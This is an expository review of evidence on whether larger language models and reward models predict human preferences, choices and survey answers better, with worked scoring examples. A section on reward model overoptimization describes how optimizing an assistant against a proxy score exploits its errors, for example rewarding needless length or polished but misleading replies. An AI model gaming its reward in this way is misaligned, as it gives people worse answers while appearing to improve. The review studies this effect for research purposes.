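# Do larger language models predict people better? Evidence on preferences, choices, moral judgments and beliefs

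## The question and how prediction of people is measured

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. In much of its training text, people state what they want, defend their choices, pass moral judgment or report what they believe. Social scientists have therefore begun to use language models to forecast how people will answer a survey or behave in an experiment, and AI developers train models to predict which of two answers a user will prefer. Whether these forecasts improve as models grow matters to survey researchers, who would like cheap pilot studies. The claim that they do improve has also become a premise in an argument about AI safety.

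An AI system that serves a *principal*, the particular person or body whose wishes it should carry out, needs an accurate idea of what the principal wants and a disposition to act on that idea. If more capable models understand people better, developers would get the accurate idea as a by-product of building more capable models, and would then only have to secure the disposition.

The researcher Paul Christiano coined the term "intent alignment", which he defined on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". Under this definition, an assistant that books a dawn flight for someone who hates early starts, because it wrongly predicts that she likes them, is still aligned. The definition does not imply that better models will make fewer such mistakes, but others have made that empirical claim. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value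 misspecification argument* (2023) argued that people could already ask GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether an outcome was good or bad and get answers "with fidelity approaching an average human". Barnett concluded that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long warned how hard it would be to specify human values for a machine, should now think alignment easier than it had. Eliezer Yudkowsky of that institute replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down", and that the hard part was shaping its preferences. Neither doubted that sufficiently capable models would predict people well, but they disagreed about how much that helps with alignment.

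Seth Herd, another writer on alignment, based a plan on this premise. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023) responds to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than humans in all respects but lacks common sense about their requests. Herd replied that understanding a request does not motivate a machine to fulfil it. He proposed pausing a model's training once it represents what people want, then directing its motivation at that representation. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) narrows the target to what a principal means by an instruction. The system learns this meaning by prediction, and making it act on the meaning is a separate engineering task. Herd put current models' understanding of what people mean at over 90%, but gave no measurement to support the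 figure. By 2025, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he thought the approach harder than before, mainly because of problems with control and conflicting goals rather than with understanding. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) disputes the premise itself, treating machine understanding of the intent behind instructions as an open problem that "requires understanding intelligence itself".

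The texts differ on what a model should understand. Barnett's standard is the judgments of ordinary people, while Herd's is what one principal means by their words. A model could do very well by Barnett's standard and still misunderstand a principal with unusual tastes.

### What "larger" can mean

A *base model* is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Further training turns it into a *post-trained model*, which follows instructions and acts as an assistant. This matters for predicting people because an assistant should usually give one good answer, whereas a population gives many. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) chose base models for their comparison of 35 released models in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*. They reasoned that post-trained models tend to collapse variance, which means putting nearly all the probability on one option when real respondents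 are divided.

"Larger" has three meanings in this literature, and they come apart.

The oldest meaning of "larger" is having more *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A second is using more *training compute*, the arithmetic done during training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, as does training a model half that size on twice the text. A small model with a long training run can outperform a bigger one with a short run, so careful studies of compute try several model sizes at each compute budget and keep the best.

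The third meaning is general capability, as measured by test results. Ziems and colleagues gave their released models tests that included exam questions, school mathematics, commonsense puzzles and programming. They then reduced each model's results to one number, the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models.

An experimenter can vary a model's parameter count and compute, hold the training text and network design fixed, and measure how prediction of people changes, but cannot set general capability in the same way. Two released models with different capability scores usually also differ in their training text, age and developer's methods, and any of these could explain a difference in how well they predict a survey. The safety argument is about capability, so controlled experiments on compute bear on it only if we assume that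 compute improves the prediction of people in the same way that it improves everything else.

None of the three meanings covers *inference-time compute*, the computation a model performs while it answers. A model that writes several pages of reasoning before choosing an option uses far more of it than a model that answers at once, even if the two have the same parameters and training. If one study lets its models reason and another does not, a difference between their results may have nothing to do with size.

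A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. Ziems and colleagues use the form

log(*L*) ≈ *β* log(*C*) + *α*

where *L* is the model's loss (a measure of error, defined below), *C* is the training compute, *α* fixes the starting level, and *β* is the slope, which is negative when compute helps. Take a slope of −0.05 for illustration. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and so removes 11% of whatever loss remained. Their own training budgets run from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. That is two tenfold steps, and at this slope they would remove about 21%. Researchers call such a pattern a *log-linear trend*, because the points fall on a straight line once compute is on a logarithmic axis. They use the same phrase when accuracy rises by a fixed number of points with every tenfold increase.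 Either way the gains are steady and the price of each further gain is ten times the last.

*Contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, can make prediction seem to improve with model size when it doesn't. In a mathematics test, the training data may include the answer key. Contamination is subtler in surveys, where it can come from published reports of the results. A model trained on a report that 70% of a country's respondents favour a policy can reproduce that figure and still fail on a question that hasn't been polled. Larger models also tend to retain more of their training text, so a score that rises with size may reflect better recall of old results. The best protection is to test models on questions that were unpublished when their training ended.

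### Scoring a prediction

Most studies of the subject, including the one by Ziems and colleagues, use only questions with a fixed list of options, because a model's forecast is then a probability for each option. Ziems and colleagues write a survey forecast as *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of answer *y* given a context *x*, which contains the question and some description of the respondent. The amount of detail in *x* limits how well forecasts can distinguish between people. If *x* describes the respondent only as a religious woman in her forties from rural Turkey, every woman who fits that description gets the same forecast.

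In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, 700 with yes and 300 with no, and a model assigns each person a 70% probability of answering yes.

This forecast is perfect as a *group-level prediction*, which is a prediction of how answers are distributed in a population or subgroup. Studies usually measure accuracy at this level with a *distance between answer distributions*. One common version takes the gap between the forecast and actual share for each option, adds up the gaps and halves the sum. This model scores 0, and a model that forecast 60/40 would score 0.10. For answers on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", some studies prefer a distance that penalises a near miss less than a far one.

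*Individual-level prediction* means forecasting the answer of one identified person and checking it against the answer that this person gave. If the model must name one answer for each respondent, its best policy is to say yes every time, which is right for 700 of the 1,000. An accuracy of 70% sounds like some acquaintance with the respondents, yet it comes entirely from the size of the majority. (Were the model to draw its answers at random, with a 70% chance of yes, it would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.)

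The *correlation across people* shows the difference. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the model forecasts a higher chance of yes for the people who do say yes. Here the forecast is the same for everyone, so it contains no information about who says what. The correlation is strictly undefined in this case, but by convention it counts as zero.

*Log loss* scores the probabilities themselves. Each person's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer that person chose. A yes given 70% has a loss of 0.36 and a no given 30% has a loss of 1.20, and the average over the thousand is 0.61. Predicting 50/50 for everybody would give an average of 0.69. Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. A no given 1% has a loss of 4.61.

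Two further models help show how the measures differ. One gives every respondent a 99% probability of saying yes, much as a post-trained model might. The other distinguishes between respondents to some extent, giving 90% to one half, of whom 450 out of 500 say yes, and 50% to the other half, of whom 250 out of 500 say yes.

| Forecast | Distance from the true split | Accuracy | Log loss | Correlation across people |
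|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% yes for everybody | 0 | 70% | 0.61 | 0 |
| 99% yes for everybody | 0.29 | 70% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 90% yes for one half, 50% for the other | 0 | 70% | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Accuracy is identical in all three rows because no forecast falls below 50%, the point at which the model would name a different answer. Accuracy therefore misses the second model's overconfidence and the real information in the third model's forecasts. The distance cannot separate the first model from the third. A group-level score can even be perfect when most individual predictions are wrong. If 700 of 1,000 people said yes, a model could match that split exactly but assign all 300 of its no answers to people who said yes, which would make it right about only 400 people.

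Many studies report a correlation across questions or experiments rather than across people. Suppose the shares of people answering yes to three questions are 70%, 50% and 20%, and a model forecasts exactly those shares for everyone. Its correlation across questions is 1, even though its correlation across people is zero on each question. Papers can describe either result as "the model's correlation with human responses", so it helps to check whether each data point is a person, a question or an experiment.

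*Pairwise accuracy* is the standard score for predicting which of two texts people prefer. It is measured on *preference pairs*, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which one somebody preferred. A *reward model* is trained to give preferred answers higher scores, and its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it does so. Guessing yields 50%. If the labels come from many people and the reward model has no information about who supplied each one, it predicts the preferences of the group rather than those of an individual.

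Log loss and accuracy can also change at different times as models grow. If a respondent will answer no to a yes-or-no question, and a small model gives that answer a 10% probability while a larger one gives it 40%, the loss on this person falls from 2.30 to 0.92. Accuracy doesn't change, because both models still predict yes. The prediction becomes correct only when the probability of no passes 50%, and accuracy then jumps. Scaling laws therefore fit loss more neatly than accuracy. Ziems and colleagues first fit loss to compute on models that they can compare under controlled conditions, then use released models to fit a second curve, either a straight line or an S-shape, that converts loss into accuracy. The second curve is less reliable for extrapolation, because it has to hold for models far beyond those used to fit it.

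### The noise ceiling

No predictor can be right about everyone, because people disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. The best score the data allow is called the *noise ceiling*, and it depends on what information the predictor has.

A predictor without information about individuals must predict the same answer for everyone, so its accuracy on the question above cannot exceed 70%, however large the model is. With full information about each person, only that person's inconsistency would limit accuracy. Researchers estimate this inconsistency by asking the same people the same question again some weeks later. The share who repeat their answer is the *test-retest consistency*, and some studies divide the model's accuracy by it. If 80% of respondents repeat their answer, a model that predicts yes for everyone scores 0.70 / 0.80, or 88%.

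The correction is meant to avoid penalizing a model for people's inconsistent answers, which is reasonable. But 88% makes a method that ignores who the respondents are look better than it is, and such a ratio means little unless the same ratio is also reported for the majority answer.

A predictor's accuracy can also exceed test-retest consistency, so consistency is not quite a ceiling. If each person has a settled answer and departs from it with probability *e* on each occasion, independently of the other, the two answers agree when the person departs on both occasions or on neither. Consistency is therefore (1 − *e*)² + *e*², and a consistency of 0.80 gives an *e* of about 0.11. A predictor that had everyone's settled answer would be right about 89% of the time, and its ratio of accuracy to consistency would be 1.11. The ratio exceeds 1 because chance departures affect both of a person's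 answers but not the prediction. A longer interval between the two answers can also raise the ratio. Over a year some people will change their minds, which lowers consistency even though the model is no better at predicting their first answers.

On these assumptions, only information about particular people can raise accuracy in the example from 70% to 89%, a difference of 19 points. A model can go from a poor forecast of the 70/30 split to a perfect one without predicting individuals with more than 70% accuracy.

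Sampling error also limits group-level scores. Ziems and colleagues scored a question for a demographic group only if at least 30 of its members had responded. If 70% of the whole group would say yes, the share in a random sample of 30 will differ from 70% by between 6 and 7 points on average, so even a model that correctly predicted 70% would show an error of that size. On preference pairs, disagreement between people limits accuracy. If three in four people prefer the first answer in every pair, a reward model that gives each answer the same score for all users can be at most 75% accurate.

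The ceiling affects how a scaling law should be read because it sets a minimum log loss. For the example question, no forecast made without information about individuals can bring the average loss below 0.61. A straight line that heads towards zero must therefore bend before it gets there, and some researchers add a constant to the formula to allow for this. When the curve for a survey flattens, the models may have stopped improving, or they may be close to the limit set by disagreement among respondents, and an estimate of the ceiling is needed to distinguish the two.

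## Reward models: predicting which answer people prefer

AI developers use reward models to predict which answers people prefer, so that people don't have to judge every answer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, an assistant produces answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers have therefore measured how a reward model's accuracy changes with its size and with the number of human judgments it is trained on.

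### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. Developers replace its last layer, which would produce probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number, the reward *r*. The model scores two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

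P(A over B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. The loss on a preference pair is the negative natural log of the probability predicted for the answer that the judge preferred. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 if that answer has the higher reward and 2.13 if it has the lower one, so training corrects the model most strongly on pairs where its prediction is confident and wrong.

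The formula assigns each answer one reward, whoever is judging. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The loss is lowest when the short answer's reward is 0.41 higher than the long one's. The model would learn the same gap if every person picked the short answer 60% of the time. A standard reward model therefore makes only group-level predictions.

### Early measurements of scaling

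*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) compared imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, with preference modelling, which trains it to score better answers above worse ones. The models had 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Preference modelling did better when the data had many grades of quality, as with summaries of a text, and its lead tended to grow with model size. It had little advantage when there were only two grades, such as whether a program passes its tests. Because the study compared training methods, it provides little evidence about how well either predicts people. One of the three graded tests measured how well models identified the most likely continuation of a passage, rather than preferences between answers.

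Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured prediction directly. Crowdworkers talked to a language model about any task they liked, and at each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful one. Seven reward models, again from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, learned from these choices and then predicted choices they had not seen. For the helpfulness data the result was roughly

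accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(*P* / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(*D* / 80,000)

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of comparisons. The paper leaves the base of the logarithm unstated, but elsewhere it puts log(64) at about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm. On that reading, ten times the parameters buy 0.007 × 2.303, or 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, and ten times the comparisons buy 3.5 points. Going from the smallest model to the largest, a factor of 4,000, adds less than 6 points. To gain 5 points a developer would need about 28 times as many comparisons or about 1,260 times as many parameters.

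The fit covers one kind of judgment from a narrow group of people. At one stage about 20 crowdworkers had supplied some 80% of the data, so a reward model could gain accuracy by learning their habits. The trend was less regular on a separate set of human comparisons between summaries. Performance changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and Bai and colleagues could not fit a simple curve to the results.

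Size helped more visibly when the data contained conflicting standards. In a second task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies. The resulting harmlessness data trained the reward model to prefer a refusal where the helpfulness data would favour a full answer. A model trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Among models trained on both, larger ones did better on each and were less affected by the proportions of the mixture. When the researchers weighted the harmlessness data ten times as heavily, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest. Larger models seem better at learning that what people prefer depends on the request.

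### WorldPM: fifteen million votes

Paid comparisons are expensive, and Bai and colleagues had only about 160,000 of them. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used public votes instead. They took questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and drew two answers to each with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker had accepted the answer). They counted the answer with more net votes as preferred, which gave them about 15 million pairs. They then trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language model, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, once on each pair.

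The researchers tracked loss on twelve test sets, none drawn from the forums, and sorted them into three groups. One group, the adversarial tests, pairs a sound answer with one that reads well but contains a factual error, strays from the topic or leaves something out. Loss on these tests fell steadily with more training data at every model size.

The objective tests pair a correct answer with an incorrect one in mathematics, programming, science and instruction-following. Whether more data helped on these tests depended on model size. With more data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on none of the six tests, the 7-billion model improved a little on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 72-billion model improved on all six.

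In the subjective tests, the preferred answer is the one a judge chose. Some judges were visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. Others were trained annotators who followed guidelines, in a dataset called HelpSteer2. GPT-4 also served as a judge, following written rules about what humans prefer. As the training data grew, loss levelled off early or rose for all three model sizes. The smallest model's results differed clearly from those of the other two, but the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters showed no notable difference.

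The first two groups of tests have an answer key. A reward model can do well on them by knowing mathematics or spotting mistakes, and larger language models are known to be better at both. Only the subjective tests measure preference alone, and even there one of the three judges is a machine. At face value, WorldPM is evidence against the idea that preference prediction improves with scale. The strength of that evidence depends on why scores on the subjective tests stayed flat.

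### Style, noise or different judges

Wang and colleagues attribute this to style. Early in training, their models relied too heavily on length. They were right 82% of the time when forum voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when voters had preferred the shorter one. With more training, accuracy rose where voters had preferred the shorter answer and held steady where they had preferred the longer one. Larger models also relied less on length. If Arena visitors and GPT-4 favour long, heavily formatted answers more than forum voters do, a model that learns the forum voters' preferences more accurately will match those of Arena visitors and GPT-4 less well.

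To test this, the researchers added a style term to each prediction, covering length, lists, headers and bold type, with weights chosen to best fit the judges' decisions. With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on the human judgments, though not on GPT-4's. More training data still brought no improvement. The HelpSteer2 results had been just as flat, and the correction barely changed them. Style can therefore explain why the larger model seemed no better, but not why training on fifteen million votes did so little to improve predictions of these judges' choices.

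Another possible explanation, label noise, fits the results poorly. If votes were unreliable, pairs decided by a wide margin should make better training data than pairs decided by a narrow margin. But models trained on margins of 11 or more votes matched the Arena visitors' choice 62.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for models trained on margins of 1 or 2. Removing pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the voters raised accuracy on this test by less than a percentage point. Noisy votes would also have held back scores on the adversarial and objective tests, but those scores improved with the same training data.

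The researchers also trained models on only the pairs where that existing reward model and the voters disagreed. These models matched the Arena visitors 37% to 38% of the time, and the researchers concluded that such votes express genuine but opposite preferences. The experiment can't establish that, because pairs selected for disagreement include both labelling errors and sincere dissent, and training on either would reverse the model's predictions.

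The noise could instead be in the test labels. The paper gives examples of Arena visitors choosing a faulty proof over a valid one and broken code over working code. Random errors like these lower every model's score. They can also make the loss rise as a model becomes more confident, because each wrong label then adds more to the loss. But the style analysis rescaled each model's confidence to fit the test before comparing losses, and more data still did not help. HelpSteer2 showed no trend either, although it had several annotators per item and checks for consensus.

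That leaves a mismatch between the people who voted and the people or machines who judged the tests. The paper's best evidence comes from two benchmarks, Arena Hard and Alpaca Eval, in which a language model acts as judge. The researchers generated 256 answers to each prompt and submitted the one that a WorldPM reward model picked. On Arena Hard the picks kept improving until about 10 million training pairs, while on Alpaca Eval the 72-billion-parameter model peaked at 0.6 million. The Arena Hard judge is instructed to value concise answers, while the Alpaca Eval judge is instructed only to pick the best output from a human perspective. The Arena Hard judge also writes its own answer first, which may help it catch errors, so the wording of the instructions may not account for the whole difference.

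The Arena visitors' choices were also more predictable than forum votes alone would suggest. A 7-billion model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs matched 62.8% of the visitors' choices, while the same base model trained on about 800,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a public collection of preference data, matched at least 65.5%. Subject matter is an unlikely cause of the gap, since training on the mathematics forum alone gave 62.9%. A mismatch between the two crowds' preferences fits these results best, and style is the part of it that the researchers could measure. WorldPM shows that learning one crowd's preferences in greater detail need not improve predictions about another crowd.

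### Ten times the size on the same judgments

A second experiment in *WorldPM* comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Wang and colleagues trained the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, without any forum training, on the same three preference datasets. The table shows how accurately the models predicted Arena visitors' choices, after the correction for style. The last column shows the average change on eight tests with an answer key, calculated from the paper's results.

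| Training data | 7 billion | 72 billion | Gain on Arena choices | Average gain on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 63.3% | 64.8% | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 63.2% | 65.1% | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 66.2% | 68.1% | 2.0 points | 5.7 points |

Ten times the parameters thus added between 1 and 2 points, close to the 1.6 points in the fit by Bai and colleagues, although the models, judges and questions were all different. Without the style correction, the three gains are 0.2, 1.2 and 2.1 points. So larger reward models predict people somewhat better when they learn from suitable judgments. But their ability to recognise correct answers improves by about two to three times as much, so gains on a benchmark that mixes the two will mostly reflect better recognition of correct answers.

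This matters when interpreting the benchmarks developers use to rank reward models. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reported gains with size for reward models that write out a rubric or their own solution before judging. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on benchmarks that also supplied four of WorldPM's nine adversarial and objective tests. Working through a problem first should help a model notice that an answer is wrong, but it is less clear that this helps it predict which of two acceptable answers a person will prefer.

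Size is also a poor guide across reward models from different developers, where differences in training data can outweigh a tenfold difference in size. Wang and colleagues found that Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 72.8% on objective tests, against 63.2% for their own 7-billion-parameter model, trained on forum votes. Alibaba's model led by only 0.6 points on the Arena visitors' choices, and trailed by more than 3 points on a benchmark labelled mainly by GPT-4. Athene, a 70-billion-parameter model from another developer, beat the 7-billion model on both of these.

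*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), is a harder successor to a benchmark on which many models had near-perfect scores. The models its developers tested scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. These prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Another part contains questions with several correct answers, where a reward model should score every correct answer above the wrong ones without strongly favouring one correct answer over another. A high score suggests that a model can judge the quality of answers, but it is weak evidence that the model can predict people's tastes, because the benchmark mostly leaves out questions where the better answer is a matter of taste.

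*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators Are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much neater scaling law for a reward-modelling method called POLAR. The method first trains a network to recognise whether two texts came from the same *policy*, meaning a language model that produces answers. The loss on this task falls as a power law in compute. However, the training labels don't involve human preferences, and a network can improve by recognising a policy's vocabulary, formatting or typical errors without learning which policy people like better. POLAR then trains the network further on human preferences, and only results from that stage are evidence of how well it predicts people.

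### How far human judges agree

Reward model accuracies in the sixties are close to the rate at which people agreed with each other in one study. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on crowdworkers' choices between replies. On about 320 test comparisons, researchers at Anthropic and these crowdworkers picked the same reply about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor agreement compared with similar projects.

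If both groups are random draws from one population, 63% agreement would put the noise ceiling somewhere between 63% and about 75.5%. The ceiling is highest if the majority is the same size on every pair. That majority would be about 75.5%, since 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63, and a predictor that always named the majority's choice would be right 75.5% of the time. The ceiling is lowest if people are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. Agreement is again 63%, but no predictor without information about the judge could exceed 63%.

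The 72% in Bai and colleagues' formula falls near the top of that range, but the reward models may still have had much to learn. Their accuracy on these 320 pairs was several points lower than on the full test set. Researchers and crowdworkers may also differ systematically, in which case crowdworkers agree more with each other than with the researchers. A firmer estimate would need several crowdworkers to judge the same pairs. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned only from the crowdworkers. A model that averages over many people's choices can predict an outsider better than a typical member of the group does.

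A reward model can also reproduce the blind spots of the people whose preferences it learns. On a small set of comparisons that the company had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the best reward model reached 86%. Another research team had reported a human average of 75%. In three of its errors, the model confidently preferred a polished but misleading reply to one that admitted ignorance. One of the misleading replies explained American presidential elections fluently but got the number of electors wrong. The crowdworkers had not been expected to check facts, and they often favoured replies with web links that did not work.

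### Accuracy when something optimises against the score

A reward model's test accuracy measures how well it predicts people's preferences between answers like those it was trained on. Developers then use the model to search for answers with the highest reward, which turns up answers the model overrates as well as good ones. If the reward is an answer's true value to people plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average only half of any gain in reward is a gain in true value. True value still rises in this simple case, but it can fall when the search reaches answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a model that has learned that longer answers are usually better will keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped being useful.

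Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judges would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised an assistant against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

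They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* draws *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself. In both cases they recorded how far the new distribution of answers had moved from the original one, using a standard measure called the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

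*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning

where *α* describes the initial gain and *β* how fast it erodes. Take *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2 in the first formula for illustration. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, and by *d* = 5 the whole gain is gone. Halving *β* doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. In the experiments *β* shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models tolerated more optimisation and led to better answers.

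More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to pass this threshold, although Gao and colleagues warned that some of their unpublished results disagreed with this. If the finding holds, a larger model cannot make up for having too few comparisons, which would seriously limit this method's use for learning one person's preferences from scratch.

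They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the choice of an answer as picking the best of many draws from a bell curve with the help of *M* comparisons, and derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit. Extra optimisation is wasted or harmful once *K* exceeds about log *M*, and extra comparisons are wasted when *K* is the smaller. The returns to data under this law are very low. If comparisons are the limit, going from 300,000 to 3 million of them raises the achievable gain by about 9%.

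In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score reached. For the smallest proxy, log *M* without the square root fitted about as well, and the square root was clearly better only for the two larger ones. The number of prompts rose in proportion to the number of comparisons, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so some of the benefit credited to comparisons may come from more varied questions.

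Both laws describe how well one neural network learns to imitate another. A gold model always gives an answer the same score and applies a single standard, so its labels contain no disagreement between people. The formula still held when Aouad and colleagues added random errors that reversed about a third of the labels. But while more data averages out errors that depend only on the gap between two scores, it doesn't average out lasting differences in taste between groups of people. Gold and proxy models may also share blind spots, because both began as language models trained on similar text. And gold scores are correct by definition, whereas Gao and colleagues note that human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted.

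Evidence from people is scarcer, but it points in the same direction. During reinforcement learning, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare successive versions of their assistant, and the reward model substantially overestimated how much the workers would prefer the later ones. Much of this error arose because the workers' conversations differed from the prompts used in training. The Bradley-Terry formula may also have contributed. If two successive improvements each raise the reward by 2, the formula adds them to get 4 and predicts that people will choose the final version over the first 98% of the time, which is probably more often than they really would.

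## Controlled training runs: one recipe with rising compute

Ziems and colleagues tested whether base models predict people better as training compute grows. Unlike reward models, which are trained on examples of the judgments they will later predict, base models are trained only on general text. Their predictions improved with compute on most of the study's tasks, but the trend varied widely between populations and between kinds of choice.

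### One recipe, seven budgets

The main experiment used 85 models that Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. All of them use the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and were trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web text. Held and colleagues chose seven compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, split each between model size and training text in several ways, and fitted their scaling laws to the best split at each budget.

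All 85 models share the same data, design and training methods, so better predictions at a higher compute budget must come from the extra compute. But a model at the top budget has more parameters and has also trained on more of the web text, so it may predict better because it had more material about people to learn from.

The design doesn't rule out contamination either, because one task uses survey answers from 2017 to 2022 and the training text may include pages that report them.

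### Opinions, laboratory choices and later life

The first task uses the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The model receives a region and some answers that describe a respondent, such as sex, generation, education and the importance of religion. It gives a probability for each possible answer to another question, such as how important family is. Ziems and colleagues compared these probabilities with the answers of a whole demographic group, so this is group-level prediction.

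Their measure of loss was the KL divergence from the survey's answer shares *p* to the forecast *q*:

KL = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

This divergence is the extra log loss from using the forecast instead of the true shares, and it is zero when the two match. If 70% of a group say yes to a yes-or-no question, the divergence is 0.02 for a forecast of 60%, 0.22 for 37% and 0.47 for 24%.

The second task draws on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments that researchers transcribed into plain language. It holds about 10 million responses from some 60,000 participants, according to *Not Even Wrong* (2025). The experiments cover decision-making, memory, learning from labelled examples, chains of decisions, and repeated choices between uncertain rewards, along with some miscellaneous tasks. *Centaur* (2024), by the same researchers, describes a model fine-tuned on Psych-101 to predict human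 behaviour.

Ziems and colleagues used 24 experiments from the collection. In a typical one, called a *multi-armed bandit*, a participant repeatedly presses one of four keys and sees how many points it earned. The model receives one participant's choices and points so far and predicts the next key. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) cautions that hidden regularities in the transcripts may contribute to a model's success. For instance, a habit of pressing the same key twice would make choices easier to predict, whatever the participant was thinking.

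The third task uses Americans' Changing Lives, a study that has interviewed the same adults repeatedly since 1986. The model might receive a person's answers from 1989, 1994, 2001 and 2011 about how often they telephone friends and relatives, and then predict their answer for 2019. The researchers chose which other answers to supply by having a language model extract the relevant variables from 379 published studies. Their sample prompt includes the person's church attendance in 2019 as well as in earlier years, which makes the task easier than a true forecast based only on past answers.

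In the last two tasks, the model predicts individuals and has a record of each person's earlier behaviour. This makes these tasks closer than the values survey to the situation of an assistant that has some information about the person it acts for.

On all three tasks, loss fell nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The *r*² of the fitted line, which is the share of the variation in loss that it accounts for, was 0.85 for the World Values Survey, 0.97 for Psych-101 and 0.88 for Americans' Changing Lives. These trends are strong, but each line is fitted to only seven points, one per compute budget. At an *r*² of 0.85, the usual 95% confidence interval for the slope extends almost half the slope's value in either direction. *SimBench*, a benchmark for released models, also shows log-linear gains with model size.

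The regularity also depends partly on question format. Held and colleagues tested several formats on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Scale accounted for 28% of the variation in loss when models gave probabilities for the option letters alone, and 61% when they gave probabilities for each letter together with the option's text. Ziems and colleagues used the second format for the values survey. That was sensible because a noisy format can hide a real trend, but surveys in other formats may show a weaker trend.

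### From loss to accuracy and general capability

The controlled models are small by current standards, and a fall in loss doesn't show how many more answers a model would get right. Ziems and colleagues therefore used their 35 released base models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, for the second stage, which converts loss into accuracy. S-shaped curves relating loss to accuracy had an *r*² above 0.4 in 16 of the survey's 17 regions, but in only 15 of the 24 psychology experiments.

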